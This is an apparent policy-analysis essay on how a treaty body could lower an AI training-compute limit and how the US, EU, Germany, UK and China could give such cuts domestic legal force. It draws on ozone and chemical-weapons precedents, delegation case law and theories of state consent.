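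Lawyers call a treaty self-executing if courts can apply it without further legislation. Sloss (2012) argues in *Executing Foster v. Neilson* that this term merges two questions: what the treaty requires of the state, and which domestic authority has to carry it out. He thinks courts should answer the second question from the constitution and statutes, not from what the negotiators supposedly intended.

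### The methyl bromide case

The closest American precedent is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on exemptions for methyl bromide under the Montreal Protocol. The protocol required developed countries to phase out the pesticide by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical.

The United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 tonnes for 16 uses. After a deadlock in November 2003, the parties agreed in March 2004 to 8,942 tonnes. Of this, 7,659 tonnes could be new production and consumption, and the other 1,283 had to come from existing stocks. The parties also said that governments should take stocks into account and apply criteria from an earlier decision. Those criteria allowed new production only if stocks were insufficient and users had taken every feasible step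 to reduce their need.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that allowed all 7,659 tonnes. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued on three main grounds:

- the agency had not reduced new production to reflect the full stocks, which were apparently at least as large as the country's whole allocation for 2005;
- it had let users without a critical need draw on the stocks;
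- it had not checked whether 8,942 tonnes was the smallest feasible amount.

The Clean Air Act lets the EPA exempt critical uses only to the extent "consistent with the Montreal Protocol". NRDC argued that the parties' decisions therefore set legal limits on what the agency could allow.

NRDC first had to show that the rule was likely to harm at least one of its members. The court initially dismissed the case on this point, but changed its mind after seeing new estimates of lifetime risk. The EPA's expert estimated a 1 in 129,000 chance that the rule would give a person nonfatal skin cancer, and the industry's expert estimated 1 in 200,000. Among NRDC's nearly half a million members, that meant two to four cases. Anyone suing to enforce a lower compute limit would find it much harder to show likely harm, because nobody has a comparable model of the risk from one training run.

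NRDC then lost on the main question. The judges held that the parties' decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts cannot enforce them. The Protocol provides that the parties will agree on critical uses but mentions no conditions. The court therefore saw the decisions as filling a gap in the treaty rather than interpreting its words. The parties had also met again to approve exemptions for 2006 without objecting to the American rule. The judges took this as a sign that governments regarded the decisions as political commitments, to be enforced by negotiation.

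The Opinio Juris blog post *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) raises doubt about whether such decisions are only political commitments. That doubt is reasonable because a decision can bind a state under international law even if that state's courts will not enforce it.

The judges also saw a constitutional problem. If the decisions were law, either Congress had given lawmaking power to an international body, or it had allowed changes to a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. The judges did not rule on whether the Constitution permits either, because they read the statute in a way that avoided the question.

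Judge Randolph illustrated the point with an imaginary treaty in which the United States, Germany and France promise to save fuel but do not say how. Their representatives later agree to lower speed limits to 45 miles per hour. He thought nobody would say that this had changed American law. A new compute limit is also a number that officials might agree on at a meeting, but a compute treaty would state the first limit, name the body that may change it and set out the procedure, so the new limit would not be supplying a detail that the treaty had left out.

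### Does the ruling cover formal adjustments?

The holding in NRDC v. EPA does not cover adjustments, because both sides agreed that the methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments. Congress had given adjustments a place in American law by defining the Montreal Protocol in the Clean Air Act to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties". The Senate had also approved the adjustment procedure in Article 2(9). Judge Edwards wrote separately to stress that the holding was narrow.

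The constitutional worry applies at least as strongly to adjustments. The parties adopted the methyl bromide decisions by consensus, so those decisions had American support, but the parties could adopt an adjustment by vote over an American objection. If courts then enforced it directly, foreign governments would have changed American law against the wishes of the President and Congress. A court could avoid this problem by holding that an adjustment only requires the EPA to write a new rule.

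### How Congress approved stricter ozone limits in advance

Congress had already provided for such rules in 1990, in section 606 of the Clean Air Act. As the U.S. Code sets it out, the EPA must speed up the phase-out of a chemical in any of three situations:

1. Scientific evidence suggests that a stricter schedule may be necessary to protect health and the environment.
2. The availability of substitutes makes a stricter schedule practicable.
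3. The Montreal Protocol "is modified" to control a substance faster than the Act does.

The first two require the agency to make a judgement, while in the third the agency has to follow the judgement the parties have already made. Under Section 614, if the Act and the Protocol conflict, the stricter provision governs.

The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments would have allowed some production of CFCs until 2000. In November 1992, the parties to the Montreal Protocol met in Copenhagen and moved the deadline to 1996. The Environmental Protection Agency adopted the earlier date by rule in December 1993, and Congress did not have to vote again. An American regulation therefore bound companies, and they could challenge it in an American court.

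The Section 606 process is too slow for a compute limit. It sets no deadline for the agency to issue a rule after the Protocol changes. Any person may petition for a rule, but the agency has 180 days to answer and, if it agrees, another year to finish the rule. Even at MIRI's threefold yearly rate, the limit would lose most of its effect in those 18 months.

Congress has not always given the parties this much influence. It used three different methods for ozone chemicals and their replacements:

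| Statute | Instruction to the EPA | Effect if the parties later tighten the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Section 606 (1990) | Match any faster Protocol schedule | The agency must write a stricter rule |
| Methyl bromide amendment (1998) | Follow the Protocol schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998, and go no further | None under this clause |
| HFC statute (2020) | Enforce a schedule written by Congress | The caps in the statute stay the same |

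The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act lowers HFC production and consumption in steps, from 90% of a baseline to 15% by 2036. Congress passed it about two years before the United States ratified the Kigali Amendment. A compute statute could likewise contain a schedule of yearly cuts. Legislators would approve every figure themselves, but they would have to guess how fast efficiency will rise.

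American companies also learn of changes under the Chemical Weapons Convention through regulations. Congress passed an implementing act in 1998, and the Department of Commerce has rules on what companies must declare. When the treaty's members change the schedules or related guidelines, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. One such rule lowered the concentration above which companies must declare mixtures containing certain Schedule 2 chemicals, in line with guidelines from the OPCW's Conference. If a treaty body lowered a compute limit, an agency would likewise have to tighten its own numerical threshold to match.

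### Can the President or an agency make the change alone?

The President cannot make a lower limit binding merely by announcing it. *Medellin v. Texas* (2008) arose from an International Court of Justice ruling that the United States had failed to inform 51 Mexican nationals of their right to consular help, and that they were entitled to have their convictions reviewed. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas.

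The justices accepted that the judgment created a duty under international law. But under the United Nations Charter, each member only "undertakes to comply" with such judgments, which the justices read as a promise that governments and legislatures would act in the future. They held that Congress, not the President, has to turn such a promise into domestic law.

Under MIRI's November draft, the United States can veto any revision, so a lower limit takes effect only if the American government at least tolerates it. But the President's agreement is not a statute. Under the September draft, the council could outvote the United States, which would strengthen the constitutional objection to revisions made without Congress's approval.

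Legal scholars disagree about how serious that objection is. Julian Ku, in *The Delegation of Federal Power to International Organizations* (2000), worried about handing federal power to officials who are outside the Constitution's system of appointment and accountability. Curtis Bradley shared the concern and proposed that courts presume decisions of international bodies have no direct domestic effect. Edward Swaine, who was more sympathetic to delegation, argued in *The Constitutionality of International Delegations* (2004) that limits on delegation exist to stop power from concentrating in one branch, whereas international delegation tends to disperse it. Oona Hathaway has argued that critics exaggerate the loss of sovereignty, because states consent to delegate and can gain from it.

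A statute like section 606 avoids much of this dispute. Under Bradley's presumption, a treaty body's decision would have no effect on companies until an American agency acted, and section 606 requires the agency to act.

### How much power can Congress hand over?

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, but courts let Congress leave details to agencies if it gives them an "intelligible principle", meaning a policy to follow and limits to stay within. The Supreme Court has struck down only two federal laws for failing this test, both in 1935.

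The US Supreme Court kept its "intelligible principle" test for delegations of power by Congress in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect "sufficient" money from telephone companies to subsidise service for poor and rural customers, without setting a maximum. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three, reasoning that "sufficient" stops the agency from collecting either less or more than the subsidies require. A compute statute could supply a similar standard by telling an agency to keep the effective compute of the largest permitted run at its original level.

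In the same case, the justices also allowed the FCC to set the charge using a private company's estimates of the fund's costs and revenues. They reasoned that the estimates have no effect until the agency approves them, and that it did not matter how often the agency agreed. A treaty body could similarly recommend a compute limit for an American agency to approve.

The comparison is imperfect because the FCC appoints the company's directors and approves its budget, whereas no American agency would have that control over a treaty body. If a statute required an agency to approve every figure the treaty body sent it, a court might conclude that foreign officials were making the decisions.

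Justice Kavanaugh's concurring opinion offers some support for a compute treaty. He wrote that limits on delegation properly play an even smaller role in national security and foreign policy. But he also objected to giving power to agencies whose heads the President cannot remove, because voters have no elected official to blame. That objection would apply even more strongly to a treaty's Director-General.

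A President might try to enforce a lower limit under an existing emergency law, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) makes this risky. The Court ruled that a 1977 law allowing the President to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, wrote that Congress must clearly authorise such an extraordinary power, even in an emergency. The three also rejected an exception for foreign affairs, at least for tariffs.

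Only three justices endorsed that reasoning, and it relied partly on the fact that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. A ban on training is not a tax, so the government would have a better argument for one. But the 1977 law covers only property in which a foreign country or foreigner has an interest. It may not cover an American company training a model on its own chips, so Congress would need to grant the power expressly.

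Lower courts have applied the intelligible-principle test generously to the HFC statute. In the D.C. Circuit's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), a small refrigerant company argued that Congress had given the EPA unlimited power to divide production and import allowances among companies. The court rejected the argument because Congress had specified the caps and modelled the programme on earlier ones. Choice Refrigerants (2026), the company that brought the challenge, asked the Supreme Court to reconsider the test if the statute passed it. The justices declined to hear the case on 22 June 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*.

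A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, but this one is consistent with the view of Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, that the justices seem to be losing interest in stricter limits on delegation. None of these cases involved a number chosen by an international body, so whether the same reasoning would apply to one remains an open question. The D.C. Circuit also noted that Congress must give more guidance where an agency's decisions affect the whole economy. A compute limit could affect a very large industry, so its statute should be more detailed than section 606.

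### The European Union, Germany, the United Kingdom and China

Legislatures elsewhere can also approve future revisions in advance, but the legal routes differ.

| Place | Governing provisions | How a lower limit could become domestic law |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Articles 216(2) and 218(9), Treaty on the Functioning of the EU | Directly, if the decision is clear and unconditional, or through EU legislation |
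| Germany | Articles 59(2) and 80(1), Basic Law | Government ordinance under a statute |
| United Kingdom | Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, plus an implementing act | Regulations, or a statutory reference to the treaty as it changes |
| China | Article 67 of the Constitution; 1990 law on concluding treaties | State Council or ministry rules, or a statute |

The European Union is the most open to direct effect. Under Article 216(2), agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states. Before a treaty body adopts a decision with legal effects, the Council, which represents national governments, sets the EU's position under Article 218(9), and the European Parliament only has to be informed. In the *Sevince* case of 1990, the EU's Court of Justice held that workers could rely in national courts on decisions of a body created by an agreement with Turkey, if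 they were clear and unconditional.

A limit of 10²³ FLOP might well be clear enough, but authorities would still need legislation to set penalties. Lowering the AI Act's threshold would not be enough, because that threshold does not ban training. The EU also might not join a compute treaty alone, since national security remains its member states' responsibility.

Germany's parliament must approve, by statute, any treaty that regulates the country's political relations or concerns matters of federal legislation. In a 2001 case about NATO's new strategy, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government may take part in developing a treaty without fresh approval, provided the development stays within the programme that parliament accepted. Parliament could authorise the government to bind companies by ordinance. Article 80(1) of the constitution requires the authorising statute to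 specify the content, purpose and scope of that power. This test resembles the American one but is written into the constitution.

Germany's legislature already lets ministries bring some changes to shipping conventions into force by ordinance. Where ministries lack that authority, the legislature may need more time to approve a change than the treaty allows, as it did with the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations.

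In the United Kingdom, a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament legislates. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the government to lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them. The Act does not count a decision made under a treaty as a new treaty unless the decision amends the original. Whether a revised compute limit counts as an amendment could depend on whether the figure is in the treaty's text.

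British shipping law can adopt treaty changes especially quickly. Section 306A of the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 lets ministers write regulations that refer to an international instrument as modified from time to time. When the treaty's rules change, British law then changes with them, without new regulations. A compute statute could use the same wording, though a company would then have to consult a treaty body's notices to know what British law required.

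China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to ratify treaties and important agreements. The 1990 law on concluding treaties requires changes to a treaty to follow a procedure comparable to the one used to conclude it. If China had accepted a clause on delegated revision, its government could argue that lowering a limit applied the treaty rather than changed it. The constitution has no general rule on whether treaties apply directly in Chinese courts.

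The State Council, China's cabinet, could put a new limit into an administrative regulation. It already regulates controlled chemicals this way, with lists that ministries can update. Criminal penalties would need a statute from the national legislature. If the leadership supported a cut, these steps would probably take little time, and foreign governments would worry more about enforcement than legal form.

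### An outline for an American statute

A statute could combine the advance approval in section 606 with much shorter deadlines and firmer boundaries. The figures below are suggestions:

1. **Initial limit.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. **Lower limits.** Within five days of a cut by the treaty body, the Secretary of Commerce must adopt it by rule. The Secretary may refuse only by publishing a finding that the body broke the treaty's procedure or exceeded the boundaries in section 3.
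3. **Boundaries.** A cut must serve to offset gains in algorithmic efficiency. The Secretary may not lower the limit by more than a factor of ten in a year, or below 10²² FLOP, without a new act of Congress.
4. **Notice.** The Secretary publishes the rule in the Federal Register and notifies every registered developer and owner of a large cluster the same day. The ban on new runs above the lower limit starts on publication.
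5. **Runs under way.** A developer may finish a run that inspectors had already approved if it ends within 30 days. Otherwise the developer must stop and keep the partly trained model under seal. In an emergency, the Secretary may stop every run above the new limit at once.
6. **Reports.** A responsible officer of each registered company signs a quarterly statement of its training compute.
7. **Civil penalties.** A violator pays the larger of $50 million or 5% of annual worldwide revenue, and must surrender or delete the model.
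8. **Crimes.** Anyone who knowingly trains above the limit, or lies in a report, faces up to ten years in prison.
9. **Higher limits.** If the treaty body raises the limit, the lower American limit remains until the Secretary changes it after public comment.
10. **Court review.** Companies may challenge a rule in one appeals court within 30 days, but must obey it in the meantime.

The Secretary's power to refuse a cut keeps an American official responsible for each new limit. The grounds for refusal are narrow, so the Secretary cannot reject a cut merely because companies dislike it. American agencies normally invite public comments before issuing a rule, but the law exempts foreign affairs functions. The statute should state that this exemption applies to cuts, since companies could start large runs during a comment period.

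Section 1 of a compute statute has to work without the other sections, so that the original limit of 10²⁴ FLOP stays in force if a court strikes down section 2. In *IGas*, the judges concluded that if they struck down the EPA's power to distribute allowances, they would also have to strike down the ban on producing HFCs without an allowance, because nobody would be able to obtain one.

The rule for runs already under way would let developers with enough chips finish. A run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP takes 30 days on about 195 H100s at full speed, or 390 at half speed. A developer using 16 H100s would need a year at full speed and would usually have to stop. The government could compensate developers cheaply, since even a complete run at the original limit costs around a million dollars.

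The Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal when they committed them. If a developer has already used 2 × 10²³ FLOP on a run when the limit falls to 10²³, the run exceeds the new limit even though the developer did nothing wrong. The statute should therefore punish developers for starting or continuing such a run after notice of the new limit, not for the total number of operations.

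The low cost of training also explains the large fines. A company might treat a fine of a few million dollars as a business expense if the banned model could earn far more. The signed statements in section 6 follow the U.S. HFC statute, *American Innovation and Manufacturing*, which requires a responsible officer to sign and attest to a company's reports. These statements would help prosecutors show that managers knew what their company was doing.

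Each member would need a comparable law, or a cut to the compute limit would bind companies in one country months before those in another. The treaty could require every state to have its law in force before joining, and could set one date for each cut to take effect everywhere.

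## What control do states give up by delegating, and what do they get for it?

A state that accepts delegated revision can no longer keep an old limit by declining to ratify a new one. In return, every other member's limit falls on the same day as its own. Without delegation, a government has full control over what its own companies may train but no control over foreign companies. Critics doubt that a state has really agreed to limits it had not seen when it joined. Even a state without such doubts may find that a cut hurts it more than its rivals.

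### How much power a revision clause grants

*The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) defines delegation as at least two states authorising an international body to decide or act. It distinguishes eight types, including legislative delegation, which lets the body amend a treaty or issue binding directives, and regulatory delegation, which lets it fill gaps in existing obligations and change a treaty's annexes and schedules.

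MIRI's drafts put the compute thresholds in the treaty's articles, so the power to change them looks legislative. If the same thresholds were in an annex, that power would look regulatory, though the effect on companies would be the same. Bradley and Kelley concede that regulation can become so extensive, or so remote from the original treaty, that it amounts to legislation. A cut from 10²⁴ to 10²⁰ FLOP would raise doubt about whether the change was still regulation, whether the threshold was in an article or an annex.

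A state also gives up more control to a body that is independent of it. Bradley and Kelley consider a body less independent if it has a precise mandate, close oversight, voluntary funding and members who can easily leave. A body can be more independent of some members than of others. Under MIRI's November draft, the United States and China can veto any change, while the other members have no vote.

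Delegation also has benefits that governments cannot easily get alone. Bradley and Kelley list specialised knowledge, more credible promises, ways to settle disputes and less renegotiation. Credibility probably matters most for a compute limit, because a government has little reason to restrain its companies unless it expects its rivals to do the same. A treaty's staff could also compare training results that competing companies would not show each other.

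### Did the state agree to the new limit?

The objection from consent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A treaty binds a state only to what that state has accepted.
2. A state cannot accept an obligation without knowing what it is.
3. When a state ratifies a compute treaty, nobody knows which limits the body will set later.
4. The state has therefore not accepted those limits, and they do not bind it.

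As a claim about treaty law, this objection fails at its second premise, because states can validly agree to a procedure. They do so whenever they accept a court's jurisdiction without knowing how it will rule. The objection is stronger as a claim about legitimacy, because a government may be legally bound by a limit that nobody in the country approved.

Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, argues that delegation is usually an exercise of sovereignty. A state chooses to grant the authority and can usually take it back, so outsiders control the state only as long as it agrees. Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, rejects the idea that joining a treaty means accepting whatever its members later decide. He cites the jurist Christian Tomuschat, who called advance consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction".

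Which of them is right depends on how the treaty defines the power. If a clause lets the body set the limit anywhere between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a state that ratifies it knows that the strictest limit it could face is 10²² FLOP. But the state does not know how valuable the forbidden training will become, so its consent is still incomplete. MIRI's drafts set no lower bound, so Tomuschat's criticism fits them much better.

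Hathaway's other reply, that a state can leave, is a weak defense of delegation under a strict compute treaty. Helfer points out that withdrawal is often very difficult in practice and does not excuse earlier violations. Hathaway accepts that leaving may have bad consequences for a state, but thinks states must be able to revoke the authority if circumstances or public opinion change greatly. MIRI's rule that a departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters has good safety reasons behind it, but when a government faces that loss, its staying is hardly evidence that it still consents. Drafters who want such exit terms need to limit the body's powers more tightly.

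Consent also comes from a particular government at a particular time, but treaties normally continue to bind a state after its government or constitution changes. Hathaway calculates that the 187 states with constitutions had adopted entirely new ones 261 times since 1960. She notes that domestic constitutions also bind later generations.

Leaders may use a treaty to get around their own legislatures. Hathaway cites research showing that governments facing more domestic actors who can block legislation are more likely to seek agreements with the International Monetary Fund, which can then demand the unpopular policies those governments want. A president who wanted strict AI rules could support a strong treaty body for the same reason. Hathaway proposes approving international agreements by much the same process as ordinary laws. In the United States, that would require a majority in both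 houses of Congress, as would a statute approving future cuts in advance.

### What a consent requirement costs

*Against Consent* (Guzman 2012) argues that international lawyers overvalue consent. If every state must agree, only changes that benefit every state can pass. Suppose a cut in the compute limit benefits nine states by 2 units each and harms a tenth by 6. The group gains 12 units overall, but the tenth state will refuse unless the others compensate it. In principle they could, since together they gain 18 units, but Guzman notes that bargaining gets harder as the number of states grows.

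He calls this a bias towards the status quo. With a compute limit, however, refusing a cut does not preserve the status quo, because better methods let developers do more with the same compute. If one state blocks every cut, the other members end up under a much looser treaty than the one they ratified, and they did not consent to that either. King's College London's *International law 'failing to protect national sovereignty'* (2025) reports a related argument by Dr Pavel, a political theorist at the college, who thinks the nearly unlimited freedom that state consent protects may undermine sovereignty.

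Guzman accepts that consent screens out rules that would do more harm than good, and that states may ignore rules imposed on them. But he considers consent a poor predictor of compliance. Developing countries accepted stricter intellectual property rules as a condition of joining the World Trade Organization, and many then complied badly. He proposes only that states give more weight to non-binding norms from international organisations and tribunals. That would not be enough for a compute limit, since a government that restrains its companies needs to know that its rivals are under a firm obligation too.

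Helfer worries more about compliance. Binding every member to a revision prevents states from staying outside it, but may increase the number that break it. An outvoted state can try to renegotiate, seek an exemption or leave, but he thinks it will most plausibly not comply. Under a compute treaty, that could mean a secret training run, which would be worse than an open refusal because the other members would not know to respond.

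Helfer finds that the risk depends on what each state gains by cheating. On some problems, including terrorism in his view, every state prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the fifteen members of the UN Security Council unanimously ordered all 191 UN members to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorist assets. The main provisions came from a convention that only four states had ratified. Helfer expects states to comply well with such orders, helped by American pressure and financial blacklists.

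In other problems, each state does best if the others cooperate and it does not. Helfer puts most global environmental problems in this group. He thinks the success of imposed rules in these cases depends heavily on the setting. Treaties can reserve some benefits for members that comply, as the Montreal Protocol does with trade and funding. Powerful states can also apply pressure, and repeated meetings can change what governments want.

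Governments disagree about what kind of problem AI is. A government that believes a sufficiently powerful model would be a catastrophe for everybody, including the country that built it, has no reason to cheat while others comply, but one that sees such a model mainly as a source of wealth or military power has a strong reason to cheat. A majority vote could therefore work among governments that share MIRI's fears and fail among the rest, even under the same treaty text.

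States that refuse to delegate may still lose the freedom they hoped to protect. Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, studied competition law, climate change and terrorism financing. He found that international law was mostly not abandoning consent, but was increasingly being sidelined by informal and unilateral arrangements, in which consent plays a smaller part and states often form a clear hierarchy. Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch, “The Decay of Consent”*, note that the article is mainly descriptive and does not try to explain the trend rigorously, so it does not prove that insisting on consent causes the trend. Still, countries that make AI chips can already attach conditions to their sale without giving buyers a vote. A small state might have more influence in a treaty body where it had a vote than under rules set by its suppliers.

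### Does delegation keep states from joining?

In theory, delegation should keep some states from joining a treaty. Helfer argues that the prospect of unwanted future rules deters ratification unless negotiators offer something in return, such as larger benefits, weaker initial standards or procedural safeguards. When governments drafted the UN Charter in 1945, smaller states objected to the Security Council's powers but won only minor concessions, because membership was so valuable to them. In the 1980s, the UN Secretariat suggested that certain treaties should enter into force automatically. States objected strongly, even though any state could have exempted itself by voting against the treaty or opting out.

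Almost every country has joined both the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though both allow delegated revision. This does not show that delegation attracted members, because the Montreal Protocol also offered money and access to trade, and most states had no chemical weapons to give up. Helfer notes that nobody had ever forced an ozone adjustment on an unwilling party, so governments may have thought the risk was small.

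*When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos, 2008) uses a large data set of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series. Almost half of the agreements delegate some authority, most often to settle disputes. Delegation to outside bodies, such as courts, is more common when agreements are hard to enforce, when there is more uncertainty, and when the parties are more numerous or varied. A compute treaty would have all these features.

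These findings cover only treaties that governments concluded, not negotiations that collapsed because a government refused to delegate, so they cannot measure how much delegation deters states from joining. Letting a court settle disputes is also usually a smaller concession than letting a council ban something a state now permits.

*International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation*, a theoretical study, is less encouraging. It models states that want to coordinate but are unsure of each other's preferences. They delegate only if their interests are fairly close and this uncertainty is small. Delegation also gives them a stronger incentive to misrepresent their preferences to pull the common policy closer to what they want. In a compute treaty, a government might exaggerate the danger of a rival's new training method or play down the efficiency of its own.

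The model seems to conflict with Koremenos's finding that delegation is more common when uncertainty is higher. One possible explanation is that uncertainty about the world encourages delegation, while uncertainty about other governments discourages it. Nobody knows how fast algorithms will improve, which makes a flexible limit attractive. But the United States and China distrust each other's intentions, which makes both reluctant to let anyone else adjust the limit.

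### How a lower limit shifts power

A cut applies the same number to everyone but does not affect everyone equally. Consider three imaginary states under a treaty with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the starting figure that Aguirre proposes:

- **Rich in chips.** It could carry out a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, and its methods have become 4 times as efficient since the treaty began.
- **Strong in algorithms.** It could carry out a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and its methods have become 8 times as efficient.
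- **Late entrant.** It could carry out a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and its methods have become twice as efficient.

The table shows the effective compute of the best model each state could train.

| State | No limit | Limit of 10²⁷ | Limit of 2.5 × 10²⁶ | Limit of 1.25 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich in chips | 4 × 10²⁸ | 4 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Strong in algorithms | 8 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
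| Late entrant | 6 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

The chip-rich state loses its lead under the original limit. Its best model has half the effective compute of the algorithm-strong state's, when it would have had five times as much without the treaty. The chip-rich state can still use its extra chips to run models for more people, or for longer, because the limit covers only training.

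If the body then cuts the limit fourfold, both leading states lose three-quarters of their effective compute, while the late entrant loses only a sixth. But the algorithm-strong state can still train a model with twice the effective compute the treaty was meant to allow. To prevent this, the body has to cut the limit eightfold instead. Because a rival invented better methods, the chip-rich state then falls to half the original level and the late entrant to a quarter.

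The fourfold cut helps the late entrant by narrowing its gap with the leader from 13-fold to 4-fold. But a lower limit also prevents the late entrant from making up for weaker methods by buying more chips, and states that trained larger models before the treaty can keep them. Many governments resent the similar division between nuclear and non-nuclear states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nearly every state could afford a run at MIRI's much lower limit, so a fourfold cut from there would reduce the late entrant's effective compute by three-quarters as well.

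The United States has far more AI computing capacity than China, so the first limit would erase more of the American advantage in training than later cuts would. Once both countries can easily reach the limit, lowering it further would not change their relative positions unless their training methods improve at different rates. American negotiators might therefore object most to the first limit, and both governments would have reason to hide new methods from the body that sets the next limit.

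### What a movable limit costs investors

Companies build data centres and assemble research teams years before they earn the money back. Suppose a data centre earns $10 million a year from training runs just below the limit, and its owner discounts future income at 10% a year. The figures are invented:

| What the owner expects | Value of the data centre |
|---|---|
| The limit never changes | $100 million |
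| A cut ends the income in exactly five years | $39 million |
| A cut could come at any time, after five years on average | $33 million |

Most of the loss comes from the cut itself, and the uncertain timing adds only about $6 million. A published schedule would therefore help investors less than they might hope, although it would let them avoid building the data centre. The owner would lose less in practice, because the chips can still run existing models. Owners who expect losses on this scale will still lobby their governments to block cuts or demand compensation.

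### Ways to limit the body's power

Drafters can give states back some control, but most ways of doing so take time. The table shows how much algorithmic efficiency would rise in the meantime, assuming a plausible period for each.

| Restriction | Delay | Gain at threefold a year | Gain at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP fixed in the treaty | None within the range | None | None |
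| Published finding on efficiency | 60 days | 20% | 34% |
| Notice to companies | 30 days | 9% | 16% |
| Confirmation by governments | 90 days | 31% | 56% |
| Finding, notice and confirmation in turn | 180 days | 72% | 142% |

A fixed range answers the consent objection most directly, because every state has accepted the lowest possible limit in advance. It causes no delay until the limit reaches the bottom of the range, which could happen within a few years. Any further cut would then need an amendment. Drafters could instead state the lower bound in effective compute, so that the limit on physical compute could keep falling as algorithms improved, but governments would argue over the efficiency estimate.

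Requiring a finding makes the body show why a cut is necessary. The treaty would need to specify whose methods the finding measures, because using the leader's methods instead of the average could double the cut, as it did for the three imaginary states. A sixty-day deadline matches the Chemical Weapons Convention's deadline for evaluating a proposed listing, though staff who tested new methods continuously could be faster.

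Advance notice of a cut in the compute limit helps companies more than governments. It does little to make the cut legitimate, and it gives developers time to start large training runs unless the ban on new runs takes effect immediately.

Confirmation is the closest option to ordinary consent and also the slowest. If every government has to confirm a cut, each has a veto. If legislatures have to vote, the delay could last years, as with ordinary ratification. A 90-day deadline after which silence counts as approval would prevent such a long delay.

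A temporary emergency cut could protect the limit while these steps took place. To cover the whole procedure, it would have to last about six months, not the 30 days in MIRI's drafts. Drafters could also require confirmation only for large changes. A cut within the range would need only a finding and short notice, while a cut below the range would need governments' agreement.
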